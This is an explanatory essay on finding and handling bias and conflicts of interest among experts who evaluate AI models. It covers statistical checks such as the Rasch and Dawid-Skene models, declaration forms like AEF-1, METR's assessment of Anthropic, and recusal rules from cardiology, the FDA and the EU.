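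After a vote-trading scandal in figure skating at the 2002 Olympics, by contrast, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score, arguing that judges could then secretly break any deal they had made. Zitzewitz found that national bias grew by about 20% after the change. The sport also replaced its scoring system in those years, which makes the effect of anonymity harder to isolate. Using a different measure, Braeunig reports that favouritism and vote trading together fell from 17.8% of the spread between judges under the old scoring system to 13.7% under the new one.

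Anonymity also made it impossible to tell favouritism from vote trading in the published data. An AI panel that wants to shield its members from pressure can avoid this problem by giving each member a code that stays the same across assessments. An analyst can then follow each member's scores from one developer to the next, while outsiders can't easily identify anyone.

### The many-facet Rasch model

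So far every member has scored every case. On a large panel, ten biologists might share 40 plans, with three of them reading each one. A biologist who happens to get the most dangerous plans will then have a high average without being severe. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, deals with this by estimating the danger of the plans and the severity of the members together. Its main equation describes the choice between two neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3:

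log odds of the higher score = danger of the case + severity of the member − difficulty of the step

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of the higher score divided by the chance of the lower one. If the right-hand side is zero, the member is equally likely to give a 2 or a 3. A member who is one unit more lenient would choose the 3 over the 2 only 27% of the time. Each step on the scale has its own difficulty, so going from 3 to 4 can take a different amount of extra danger than going from 0 to 1.

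An analysis for one panel would go like this:

1. The organiser distributes the plans so that members overlap. Two members who share no plans can still be compared if a third has scored some of each one's plans.
2. A program finds the values for danger, severity and step difficulty that make the actual scores most likely.
3. The program subtracts the score it would expect from each member on each plan from the score the member gave.
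4. The analyst looks for patterns in what is left over, such as one member's scores always falling below expectation for one developer.

*Judging Debacle in Pairs Figure Skating* quotes Mary Lunz, whose company used the method for medical certification, as saying that Olympic officials could have corrected for judges' severity as soon as the scores were in. It also reports that a researcher named Looney found that a Rasch adjustment would have given the 1994 Olympic figure skating title to Nancy Kerrigan instead of Oksana Baiul. Such an adjustment can change who wins without establishing why the judges differed. Braeunig notes that Looney offered national bias only as a probable cause of some unusual scores and didn't test that explanation.

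The model can't separate severity from bias if a member has scored only plans from the developer they have a tie to. It also fails if most of the panel shares the bias. If seven of the ten biologists underrate the danger of one developer's plans, the model will underestimate it too, and the three fair biologists will seem prejudiced against the developer.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Some panels give verdicts such as "safe" or "dangerous" instead of scores. The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how often each member makes each kind of mistake, without needing an answer key:

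1. Take the majority verdict on each case as the provisional right answer.
2. Work out how often each member calls a provisionally dangerous case safe, and how often they call a provisionally safe case dangerous.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the chance that each case is dangerous, so that more reliable members count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

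The method can make good use of a biased member. Suppose a lenient member misses half of all dangerous cases but calls only 5% of safe ones dangerous. When she calls a case safe, the odds that it is safe only roughly double, because she also calls many dangerous cases safe. When she calls a case dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous rise tenfold. A simple majority vote would give both verdicts the same weight.

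To detect a bias towards one developer, the analyst must estimate a second set of error rates for that developer's cases, which requires many more verdicts. The method also assumes that members make their mistakes independently. If three of five members rate a developer's dangerous answers as safe, the first step labels those answers safe. The two members who objected then appear to raise false alarms, so the next round gives them less weight. The method can therefore assign a very high probability to a wrong answer.

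### Leave-one-out checks

A leave-one-out check needs no statistical model. The analyst recalculates the panel's result without each member in turn and sees whether the verdict changes. In the earlier example with scores of 6, 6, 5, 7 and 1, removing the 1 changes the verdict from a pass to a finding of danger, while removing any other score does not change it. The verdict therefore depends on one person's score, and readers should know that whether or not the person is biased.

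The check measures influence, so it would flag a lone specialist who is right as readily as a biased member. It can also miss two members who share a bias. If the scores are 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, removing either of the low scores raises the mean from 4.0 to only 4.75, which doesn't change the verdict. Leaving out two members at a time would catch such a pair, and a panel of five has only ten pairs to try. But if three of the five are biased, the recalculated results will make the two fair members look biased instead.

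### Planted cases

An organiser can mix cases with known answers among the real ones. For a scoring panel, a chemist might add an error to a working plan that would ruin it, or take a failed plan from the literature whose flaw is well documented. The members shouldn't be able to tell which cases are planted.

Planted cases can expose a bias that the whole panel shares, because the right answer comes from outside the panel. A handful of them could reveal an error like Panel A's, which kappa, the Rasch model and leave-one-out checks would all miss. The analyst also needs fewer cases, because they do not have to allow for noise in colleagues' scores. With a noise standard deviation of 1.5, eight planted cases give an 80% chance of detecting a member whose scores are consistently 1.5 points too high or too low. Detecting a bias of that size towards one developer takes about 16 planted cases that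 seem to come from that developer and 16 that seem to come from others.

The method depends on the answer key, which may contain the same mistakes the panel makes if the people who wrote it trained with the panel's members or share their assumptions. For weapons, the most useful planted case would be a dangerous plan that is known to work, and few organisers would want to give one to a panel. Planted cases also tend to be clear-cut, because someone has to be sure of the answer. Bias can affect judgements of ambiguous cases more, so a biased member could do well on every planted case and still favour the developer on the real ones.

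For a red team, the organiser would plant flaws in a test version of the model, which is one of the few ways to detect a member who keeps quiet about what they find. If a competent red-teamer has a 30% chance of finding each of ten separate flaws, the chance of finding none of them is about 3%. A member who reports nothing is probably either keeping quiet or much less skilled than the organiser thought, and both are worth knowing.

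### When the outlier is right

Except for planted cases, all these methods compare each member with the rest of the panel, so they will flag a member who sees a danger that everyone else has missed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions*, Zitzewitz cautions that excluding extreme scores looks good but "may come at a real cost".

Collecting more outlying scores from the same member doesn't settle whether that member is biased or better informed. Suppose 10% of members are biased, 5% are better informed, and 85% are ordinary. Biased and better-informed members both give outlying scores half the time, while ordinary members do so only 5% of the time, through noise. After one outlying score, the chance that the member is biased is 43%, and the chance that they are better informed is 21%. After three in a row, noise is a very unlikely explanation, and the chances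 are 66% and 33%. The odds of bias rather than better judgement are still two to one, as they were at the start, and more outlying scores wouldn't change them.

An organiser needs evidence that would look different in the two cases.

| Evidence | Suggests bias | Suggests better judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the member differs from the others | On one developer's cases, whatever the subject | On one subject, whoever the developer is |
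| The member's reasons | General impressions, or objections they don't raise about other developers | A specific claim that another expert can check |
| Planted cases | Mistakes that favour one side | Right answers where colleagues are wrong |
| Specialists from outside the panel, with no tie | They side with the other members | They side with the outlier |

A checkable reason is usually the quickest of these to obtain. If a chemist gives a plan a low score because one reaction would not work at the stated temperature, other chemists can check the reaction, and the first chemist's shares in the company do not affect the answer. Reasons are less useful when they depend on taste or on how much risk is acceptable.

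A member can also be both biased and better informed, as Kyle and Camara's study of drug committees suggests. A tie to a developer can shape a member's standards even if he has no wish to help it. According to Braeunig, one explanation for national bias in sport is that judges and athletes from the same country have learned the same idea of a good performance. Someone who used to work for a developer may likewise find its safety arguments convincing because he learned to reason about risk there. He would pass a test of sincerity even though his errors favoured the developer.

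None of these statistics can explain the 0 for uplift that the third chemist gave Mythos 5.1. Each chemist rated only their own scenario, so there is one score per case and nothing to compare it with. Anthropic could learn a lot by having all three chemists rate all three transcripts. If the other two also gave the third chemist's transcript a 0, the scenario would explain the low score. If the third chemist gave all three transcripts a 0, that chemist was probably harsh towards the model, unless they could point to errors in the other two transcripts that the other chemists had missed.

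## Finding bias through declarations of interest

A declaration of interest is a statement, usually on a form, of the ties that give someone a stake in the result. A panel member can complete one before scoring anything, whereas a statistical test may need dozens of scores to detect one member's bias. If the third chemist who tested Mythos 5.1 owned shares in Anthropic, or was about to join a rival, a well-designed form would have revealed that, though it would not have shown whether the score of 0 for uplift was right.

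### What a form can and can't show

Some ties leave records, so an organiser can check a member's shares, consulting fees and past jobs against contracts and public profiles. Talks about a future job are harder to check, because often only the member and the company know about them. A member may not know about some ties, such as her brother's investments or those of her employer's biggest donor.

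A yes-or-no form also loses much of the useful information. On the FDA's drug committees, sitting on the advisory board of a drug's maker was associated with a far larger shift in votes than having ties to both the maker and its competitors, but members of either kind would tick "yes" if asked about ties to industry. The company, the kind of tie, the amount and the dates all help a reader judge how worried to be.

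A declaration of interests form has no obvious place to record prejudice. An organiser could ask members to list their public statements about the developer or the risk, which would at least identify people with firm views. But the list would not show whether those people were prejudiced, because the biologist who calls AI-assisted weapons a fantasy would list the same articles either way.

Hopes of future access are also hard to declare usefully. Nearly every evaluator that depends on invitations has them, so declaring them doesn't help readers distinguish between evaluators. A declaration also doesn't show how much these hopes affected any particular judgement.

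### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, is the closest thing the field has to a common declaration form. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the forum. So the evaluators who wrote the standard also fill in its checklist. At medical journals, by contrast, editors write the rules that authors have to follow.

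As Bak-Coleman quotes it, section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider (the developer) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator that the developer controls can't meet this condition by disclosing that control.

Section 2.4 instead requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and it includes more specific questions. Question 2.4(3) covers shares in the evaluator that a competitor of the developer owns. Question 2.4(5) covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. The section also covers shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly.

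An evaluator can meet the disclosure condition however many conflicts it has, as long as it reports them. This is reasonable in a field with few experts, but compliance with section 2.4 shows only that the evaluator was open about its conflicts, so a reader still has to look at what it disclosed.

The AI Evaluator Forum later proposed stricter terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, its open letter of September 2026, calls on evaluators to mitigate conflicts of interest as well as disclose them. It also says that frontier AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant commercial dealings with an embedded evaluator, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

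### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in November that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on catastrophic risks from AI. He pointed to people who had moved between developers, evaluators and funders or held overlapping roles, such as a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. People involved in the forum responded by referring him to AEF-1, and in December he published a second post listing what he saw as its loopholes.

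Bak-Coleman has a strong opinion of his own, and has described claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims". But most of his objections are about wording, and readers can check them against the clauses he quotes.

Bak-Coleman's objection about past and future jobs is the easiest to confirm. The question in 2.4(5) concerns only people who work for the developer or a competitor during the evaluation. Someone who resigned the week before, finished a consulting contract the month before or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. He also cites an economist who left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the economist's previous job.

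Neither example shows that the person was biased, and the general requirement in section 2.4 arguably covers both, since a recent job with the developer is an obvious potential conflict. Bak-Coleman's more careful claim, that no *specific* question would catch such ties, is right on the wording he quotes. But the general clause leaves people with a conflict to decide whether it is relevant. They may well decide that it isn't, since most of the forensic experts in Murrie's survey thought themselves relatively free of bias.

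Disclosure rules in other fields explicitly cover past interests. The journal PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and the standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the previous 36 months. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so either rule would probably have covered the consultant. The closest precedent for job negotiations is the main US criminal law on officials' conflicts of interest. It also applies to outside advisers who serve as temporary government employees, as members of the FDA's drug committees usually do. Without a waiver or exemption, they may not take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job.

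The objection about competitors is partly right. Section 2.2 mentions only control by the developer under assessment, so it doesn't explicitly stop one developer from controlling the evaluator that assesses another. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

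The forum's September letter had already closed much of this gap for embedded evaluators, because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, including rivals. A small stake, like one acquired in a funding round, would probably still be acceptable if the evaluator disclosed and mitigated it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about their treatment guideline panels. They count a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant, and a panellist with such a tie can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

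In Bak-Coleman's story, an evaluator gives shares in the developer to a sister, and AEF-1 has no specific question that would reveal this. But AEF-1 is less unusual in this respect than Bak-Coleman suggests. The US rules on conflicts of interest in federally funded health research also cover no relatives beyond a spouse and dependent children, so they would miss the sister's shares too. Asking members about shares they have recently given away would reveal such a gift without requiring everyone to investigate their relatives' savings.

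In the same story, the evaluator's father invests in the developer and funds the evaluator through his charity. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such a stake matters most when one donor provides much of the budget, because staff could lose their jobs if that donor left. It is also hard to trace, because the evaluator would have to find out what its donors own. A donor's influence need not favour the developer, since someone who gives because he fears AI may prefer alarming findings even if he owns shares in the company.

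| Tie | AEF-1 | Rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Ruled out | The forum's letter also rules out other significant business with frontier AI companies |
| A competitor controls the evaluator | Not expressly ruled out | The forum's letter rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company |
| A member has a tie to a competitor | Specific question about current jobs | A heart-guideline panellist can't vote on the affected recommendations |
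| A member recently worked for the developer | No specific question | PNAS counts the previous 48 months |
| A member is negotiating a job with the developer | No specific question | US law bars government advisers from taking part without a waiver or exemption |
| A sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question | US health-research rules don't cover her either |

Adding a question for every row would take little effort. But in a field this small, nearly everyone would have something to declare on such a broad form, and readers might start ignoring declarations, including the few that matter. Asking for dates and amounts would help readers tell an old lecture fee from a current job offer.

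### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from an assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

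The answer was accurate, because an applicant doesn't yet work for the company. Bak-Coleman's claim links to the assessment's own section of process disclosures, which suggests that METR volunteered the information even though the checklist question didn't require it. If so, the general duty to disclose brought out information that the checklist question missed, and a reader who looked only at the checklist would have been misled.

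Bak-Coleman doesn't report when the talks began, what the evaluator worked on or whether METR changed that person's role. Those details matter more than the checklist answer. Someone who checked a few calculations after the main conclusions were settled could have done little damage, whereas someone who interviewed Anthropic's staff or drafted the summary could have influenced the whole team.

METR also had an interest as an organisation. KSL, a news outlet in Utah, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that developers have given it access to their models and tokens (credit for using them). METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. On 12 September, while the work was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for evaluators embedded in AI companies and named METR as a suitable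 one. METR therefore had the prospect of a larger role at the company it was assessing. This interest could arise without anyone at METR acting improperly, and asking about current jobs would not reveal it.

### What an unwelcome finding proves

METR's assessment was critical of Anthropic. After reading the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

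The finding is evidence against METR being biased towards Anthropic, but its strength depends on how likely a biased evaluator would have been to publish it anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is biased towards the developer. If a fair evaluator would publish such a finding 90% of the time and a biased one 50% of the time, publication lowers the reader's estimate to 19%. But if the evidence is so clear that even a biased evaluator would publish 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 28%.

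An evaluator can also publish an unwelcome finding in a milder form than the evidence warrants. METR's confidence interval runs from a moderate speed-up to nearly a tripling, and a friendly team could emphasise the lower end. The published figures show no sign that METR did this, but the finding doesn't rule it out, especially for one member whose contribution nobody outside the team can see.

It isn't clear how unwelcome the main result was to Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive was campaigning for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. Some investors may also have liked hearing that a company about to sell shares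 was improving its products twice as fast. The criticism of the public risk report was more awkward, because it concerned the accuracy of what Anthropic had told the public.

The acceleration was not a complete surprise either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evidence changed its members' minds, which is some reassurance about prejudice. It is much less reassuring about a conflict of interest, since someone can change their mind about the facts while still hoping for a job.

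Following the evaluator's findings over time would be a better test. METR had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, so this was the second significant criticism in six months, which is stronger evidence of independence than one criticism alone. But a developer can still benefit from an evaluator that criticises its arguments while agreeing with its overall conclusion, as METR did in May when it accepted that the risk was very low.

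Readers also need to see enough of the evidence to judge for themselves, and Anthropic removed a lot of it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team. If the assessment showed who had disagreed and why, readers could judge whether the member in job talks had consistently favoured the milder interpretation.

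Declarations by METR's staff also don't cover the people who supplied the evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Many of those employees presumably had a financial interest in the coming share sale, which could have biased their estimates, and even an impartial evaluator could pass that bias on. The benchmark index was also Anthropic's own version of a public one.

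### How often evaluation reports disclose conflicts

METR's disclosures seem extensive compared with earlier practice. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside evaluators. They scored by hand how fully each report covered each of nine topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

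The topic closest to conflicts of interest is "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored 0 on integrity and three scored 1, for an average of 0.15. The average was 1.15 for how the tests worked and 1.25 for what they covered. Twelve reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds.

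The three reports that scored 1 on integrity all came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. All seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute) scored 0. One might expect outside evaluators to say more about their independence, since it is much of the reason for using them.

These scores measure disclosure, so a report with a 0 may come from evaluators who had no conflicts and didn't think to mention it. The category also combines selection with payment, so the 17 reports can't be read as a count of missing conflict declarations. All 20 reports appeared before AEF-1, so they can't show whether the standard has improved disclosure.

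Staufer and colleagues also scored 25 earlier works on evaluation by how strongly they recommended reporting each topic. Fourteen did not mention how evaluators were chosen or paid, while eight made reporting this a central argument. An evaluator who followed one of those 14 closely could have written a thorough report without saying who paid for it.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, suggests that more disclosure can be harmful. The researchers asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a better view, advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers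 told some of the estimators about that conflict and kept it from others.

Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure therefore roughly doubled the distortion. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration.

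Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that, having warned the other person, they are morally free to pursue their own interest. On an AI panel, a virologist who has declared her shares might feel less need to question her own lenient scores.

The experiment is only partly comparable to an AI panel. The advisers were students with no professional reputation to lose, and they knew exactly which answer would earn them more. A panel member usually has a vaguer incentive and has to give reasons that colleagues can check. The experiment shows that disclosure can increase an adviser's bias, but not that it usually does.

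Disclosure helped under some conditions in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who faced disclosure were more likely to avoid the conflict, and their advice improved. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could also reduce bias where advisers had a strong norm of putting the people they advised first. These results favour asking AI experts to declare their interests before they join a panel, while they can still sell shares or put off job talks.

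Even an honest declaration of interest does little if its readers don't know how to use it. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), by Leslie John and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which only some reviewers saw the authors' declarations before assessing a manuscript. Seeing the declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings of its quality. The reviewers may have judged correctly that the papers were sound, or they may not have known how much to discount them.

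Someone other than the reader can judge whether a declared interest matters. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) describes how RAND follows US rules for federally funded health studies. Researchers disclose their significant financial interests to the general counsel's office, which decides whether they amount to a conflict. If they do, the office writes a management plan with the researcher and the division's managers. It also makes sure someone reviews earlier work where the rules require it. Under a system like this, the METR evaluator in job talks would not have had to decide alone whether the talks mattered.

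## Recusal, exclusion and balanced membership

An organiser who learns of a member's tie can do anything from publishing it to removing the member. The right choice depends on how the member could affect the result, whether through scoring, discussion, drafting or the choice of tests.

### Degrees of recusal

The table lists the main responses, roughly from weakest to strongest. "Open" means that the member can still influence the result in that way.

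| Response | Score | Discussion | Drafting | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Taking part without a vote | Closed | Open | Open unless barred separately | Open |
| Leaving for one question | Closed for that question | Closed for that question | Open if a shared summary covers it | Open if the tests came first |
| Full recusal | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
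| Replacement | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed, and someone else runs the tests |
| Cooling-off period | Closed while it lasts | Closed while it lasts | Closed while it lasts | Closed while it lasts |

Disclosure relies on readers to take a panel member's ties into account, so readers must be able to see those ties. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

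Taking away a biased member's vote can leave much of the bias in place. In the earlier example, where a biased member spoke before anyone had scored, more than half of the error remained without that member's score.

Full recusal prevents a biased member from influencing the panel in any way from that day on, but it doesn't undo earlier influence and it can leave the panel without needed expertise. If the only virologist on a red team is recused, the team is as likely to miss a flaw in virus production as if she had kept quiet about it. In the earlier example, that probability was 92%. Removing a sole specialist therefore makes sense only if the organiser can replace her.

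A cooling-off period keeps people from joining a panel for some time after they leave a developer, or from joining a developer for some time after they leave the panel. Brundage and colleagues recommend both. A ban on later jobs is the only response in the table that directly addresses a member's hopes of being hired, as with the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic. But good candidates may refuse to serve if they then can't work for the main employers in their field for a year.

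### Three sets of rules

The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) write joint treatment guidelines. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) bars employees and directors of health-care companies from the writing panels and requires at least 51% of a panel's members to have no relevant tie. Members with relevant ties may discuss everything but can't vote on recommendations that their ties affect. Staff check members' declarations every six months against a federal database of company payments. No such database exists for AI developers' payments to experts.

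The rules now cover a shorter period. The AHA/ACC (2019) policy counted ties from the previous year and required members of panels on disease prevention to stay free of relevant ties until a year after publication. The 2025 version counts ties from only the previous six months, and its restrictions end at publication.

The FDA decides case by case whether to recuse a committee member with a financial interest or grant a waiver, according to testimony from the consumer group CSPI (2024). It can grant a waiver if the interest is remote or minor, or if its need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. Before the meeting, the FDA must publish the nature and size of the waived interest and its reasons for granting the waiver.

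The EU has written rules specifically for AI experts. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to advise on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for, or having a contract with, any AI provider during their two-year term. Commission officials assess other ties and can reject a candidate or impose restrictions. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), they can exclude a member from drafting, certain meetings, or discussing or voting on particular items.

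| | AHA/ACC | FDA | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic bar | Company employees and directors, and anyone who lives with a director | Members with a disqualifying interest and no waiver | Current employees and contractors of AI providers |
| Threshold for other ties | More than $10,000 in total from relevant companies | Whether the need for the member outweighs the conflict | Whether the tie could compromise independence, or reasonably appear to |
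| Who decides | Senior staff of the two bodies | The agency | Commission officials |
| What the public sees | Relevant ties, and recusals by author and section | Waived interests and reasons, but not members' full forms | Every member's declaration |

The cardiology organizations publish the most useful record, because a reader can see which members sat out which votes. The EU regulation requires the Commission to publish members' declarations but doesn't mention publishing any restrictions the Commission has imposed. A reader may therefore see that a member has declared a tie without knowing whether that member helped to write an opinion.

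Section-by-section recusal works well for a heart guideline because it covers many products, and a cardiologist paid by one manufacturer can still vote on most of them. An assessment of a single AI model involves only one developer, so a member who can't vote on that developer's product can't vote at all. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, so a reviewer with ties to one could sit out only that company's grades. But if ties to competitors also counted, as they do for the organizations that write heart guidelines, the same reviewer would have to sit out all nine.

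On the EU panel, voting matters less than drafting. An official warning about a model, called a qualified alert, needs majority support from the panel. Even if each of the other 59 members is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the result only about 10% of the time. But for many tasks the Commission may appoint just one lead author and two contributors. A lead author with a conflict of interest could influence the text far more than the vote, so barring members from drafting is probably the Commission's most valuable power.

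The EU's automatic bar covers only current ties. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the paper that recommends cooling-off periods, left OpenAI in late 2024 and joined the panel about a year and a half later. A two-year cooling-off period would have excluded him, but a one-year period would not have. The bar also doesn't expressly cover shares. Members declare investments above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes, and officials decide what to do about them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse an earlier paper's stricter rule, which requires recusal for anyone who directly owns shares in the developer or whose immediate family does.

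### The case against strict exclusion

People with ties often know the most. An older report by the National Academies found that the FDA's definition of a disqualifying interest had become so broad that it covered nearly every committee member. The FDA later commissioned a study of committees free of all conflicts. According to The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers*, the study found that such committees would be expensive and slow to assemble, and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. The result suited the FDA, which wanted to keep granting waivers.

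The economist Danielle Li (2017) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, using nearly 100,000 NIH grant applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant's field if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Applicants with many such reviewers may be better scientists, so Li compared applicants who had the same number but differed in how many were permanent members of the review panel, who have more influence than temporary ones. She judged quality by citations to papers on the same topic as the application, whether or not the NIH had funded it.

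Each additional permanent member close to the field raised an application's chance of funding by about 2% in relative terms, regardless of its quality. But these reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, and Li concluded that seeking impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse.

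The reviewers in Li's study were close to the applicants' subject but were not the applicants' business partners. Her result supports keeping a virologist who has spent her career studying the viruses in question, even if she is partial to her own field. It gives much weaker support for keeping a virologist who owns shares in the developer, because the shares give her a financial stake but no additional expertise.

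A simple calculation shows how much bias a panel can tolerate in return for expertise. Suppose a panel of five averages its scores, and each ordinary member's score contains noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One member has a bias of b points and noise of t points. If everyone scores independently, keeping that member reduces the mean squared error (the average of the squared gap between the panel's result and the right score) as long as:

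b² < 5.06 − t²

The limit is lower if the member influences colleagues before they score. The right-hand column assumes that each colleague's score shifts by a fifth of the member's bias, as in the earlier example.

| Member with the bias | Largest bias worth keeping, independent scores | Same, if the member speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member (noise of 1.5) | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
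| Specialist (noise of 0.5) | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

The organiser rarely knows the size of the bias, and mean squared error weights a false alarm and a missed danger equally. The bias is also in the same direction every time, so a developer that repeatedly faces the same panel would keep benefiting from it. Even so, the calculation shows that excluding a mildly biased specialist can make a panel less accurate, and that keeping the specialist is safer if members score before they talk.

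### The case for it

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted no conflicts of interest on the EU panel. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (ICCL, 2024) argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission could not manage these conflicts and had to eliminate them. ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, because European governments fund many excellent researchers. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, disagreed in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He wrote that the best AI experts have often had research grants or red-teaming contracts from industry, and thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial.

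ICCL's strongest argument was legal. The EMA had refused to authorise Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence, after an evaluation involving an expert with a conflict of interest. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled the refusal in March 2024. Its *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) explains that the agency could not require the manufacturer to prove that the expert was biased. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024), the conflict compromised the agency's impartiality regardless of how the expert had behaved.

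The ruling immediately delayed the EMA's review of Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug. Because of concerns about conflicts of interest, the agency annulled the advice that a group of neurologists had given days earlier. Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that the decision had nothing to do with the drug itself. An AI developer could likewise challenge an unwelcome decision by pointing to one member's shares, even if that member had argued in the developer's favour. An official panel therefore has a reason for strict exclusion that a voluntary evaluation lacks.

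ICCL also suggested a compromise in which the Commission, if it ran short of experts without conflicts, could put those with conflicts on a separate advisory forum. A panel can also call them as witnesses. A chemist with shares in an AI company could explain a difficult synthesis step, answer questions and leave before the panel discusses the model. She could still slant her explanation, but she couldn't score the model, draft the report or decide which other tests to run.

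A red team can use people with ties in a similar way, because a dangerous answer is evidence no matter who obtained it. The organiser could let a virologist who owns shares in the developer attack the model, and count any finding that someone else can reproduce. But the organiser should give no weight to her failure to find anything, and should have another virologist test the same areas.

Former employees' shares are a particular problem in AI because they can be worth far more than the heart bodies' $10,000 threshold. Under their rules, selling publicly traded shares ends the tie immediately, but an expert with shares in a private company may not be able to sell them. The organiser would then have to either recuse that person or use them as a witness.

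### What to do about strong opinions

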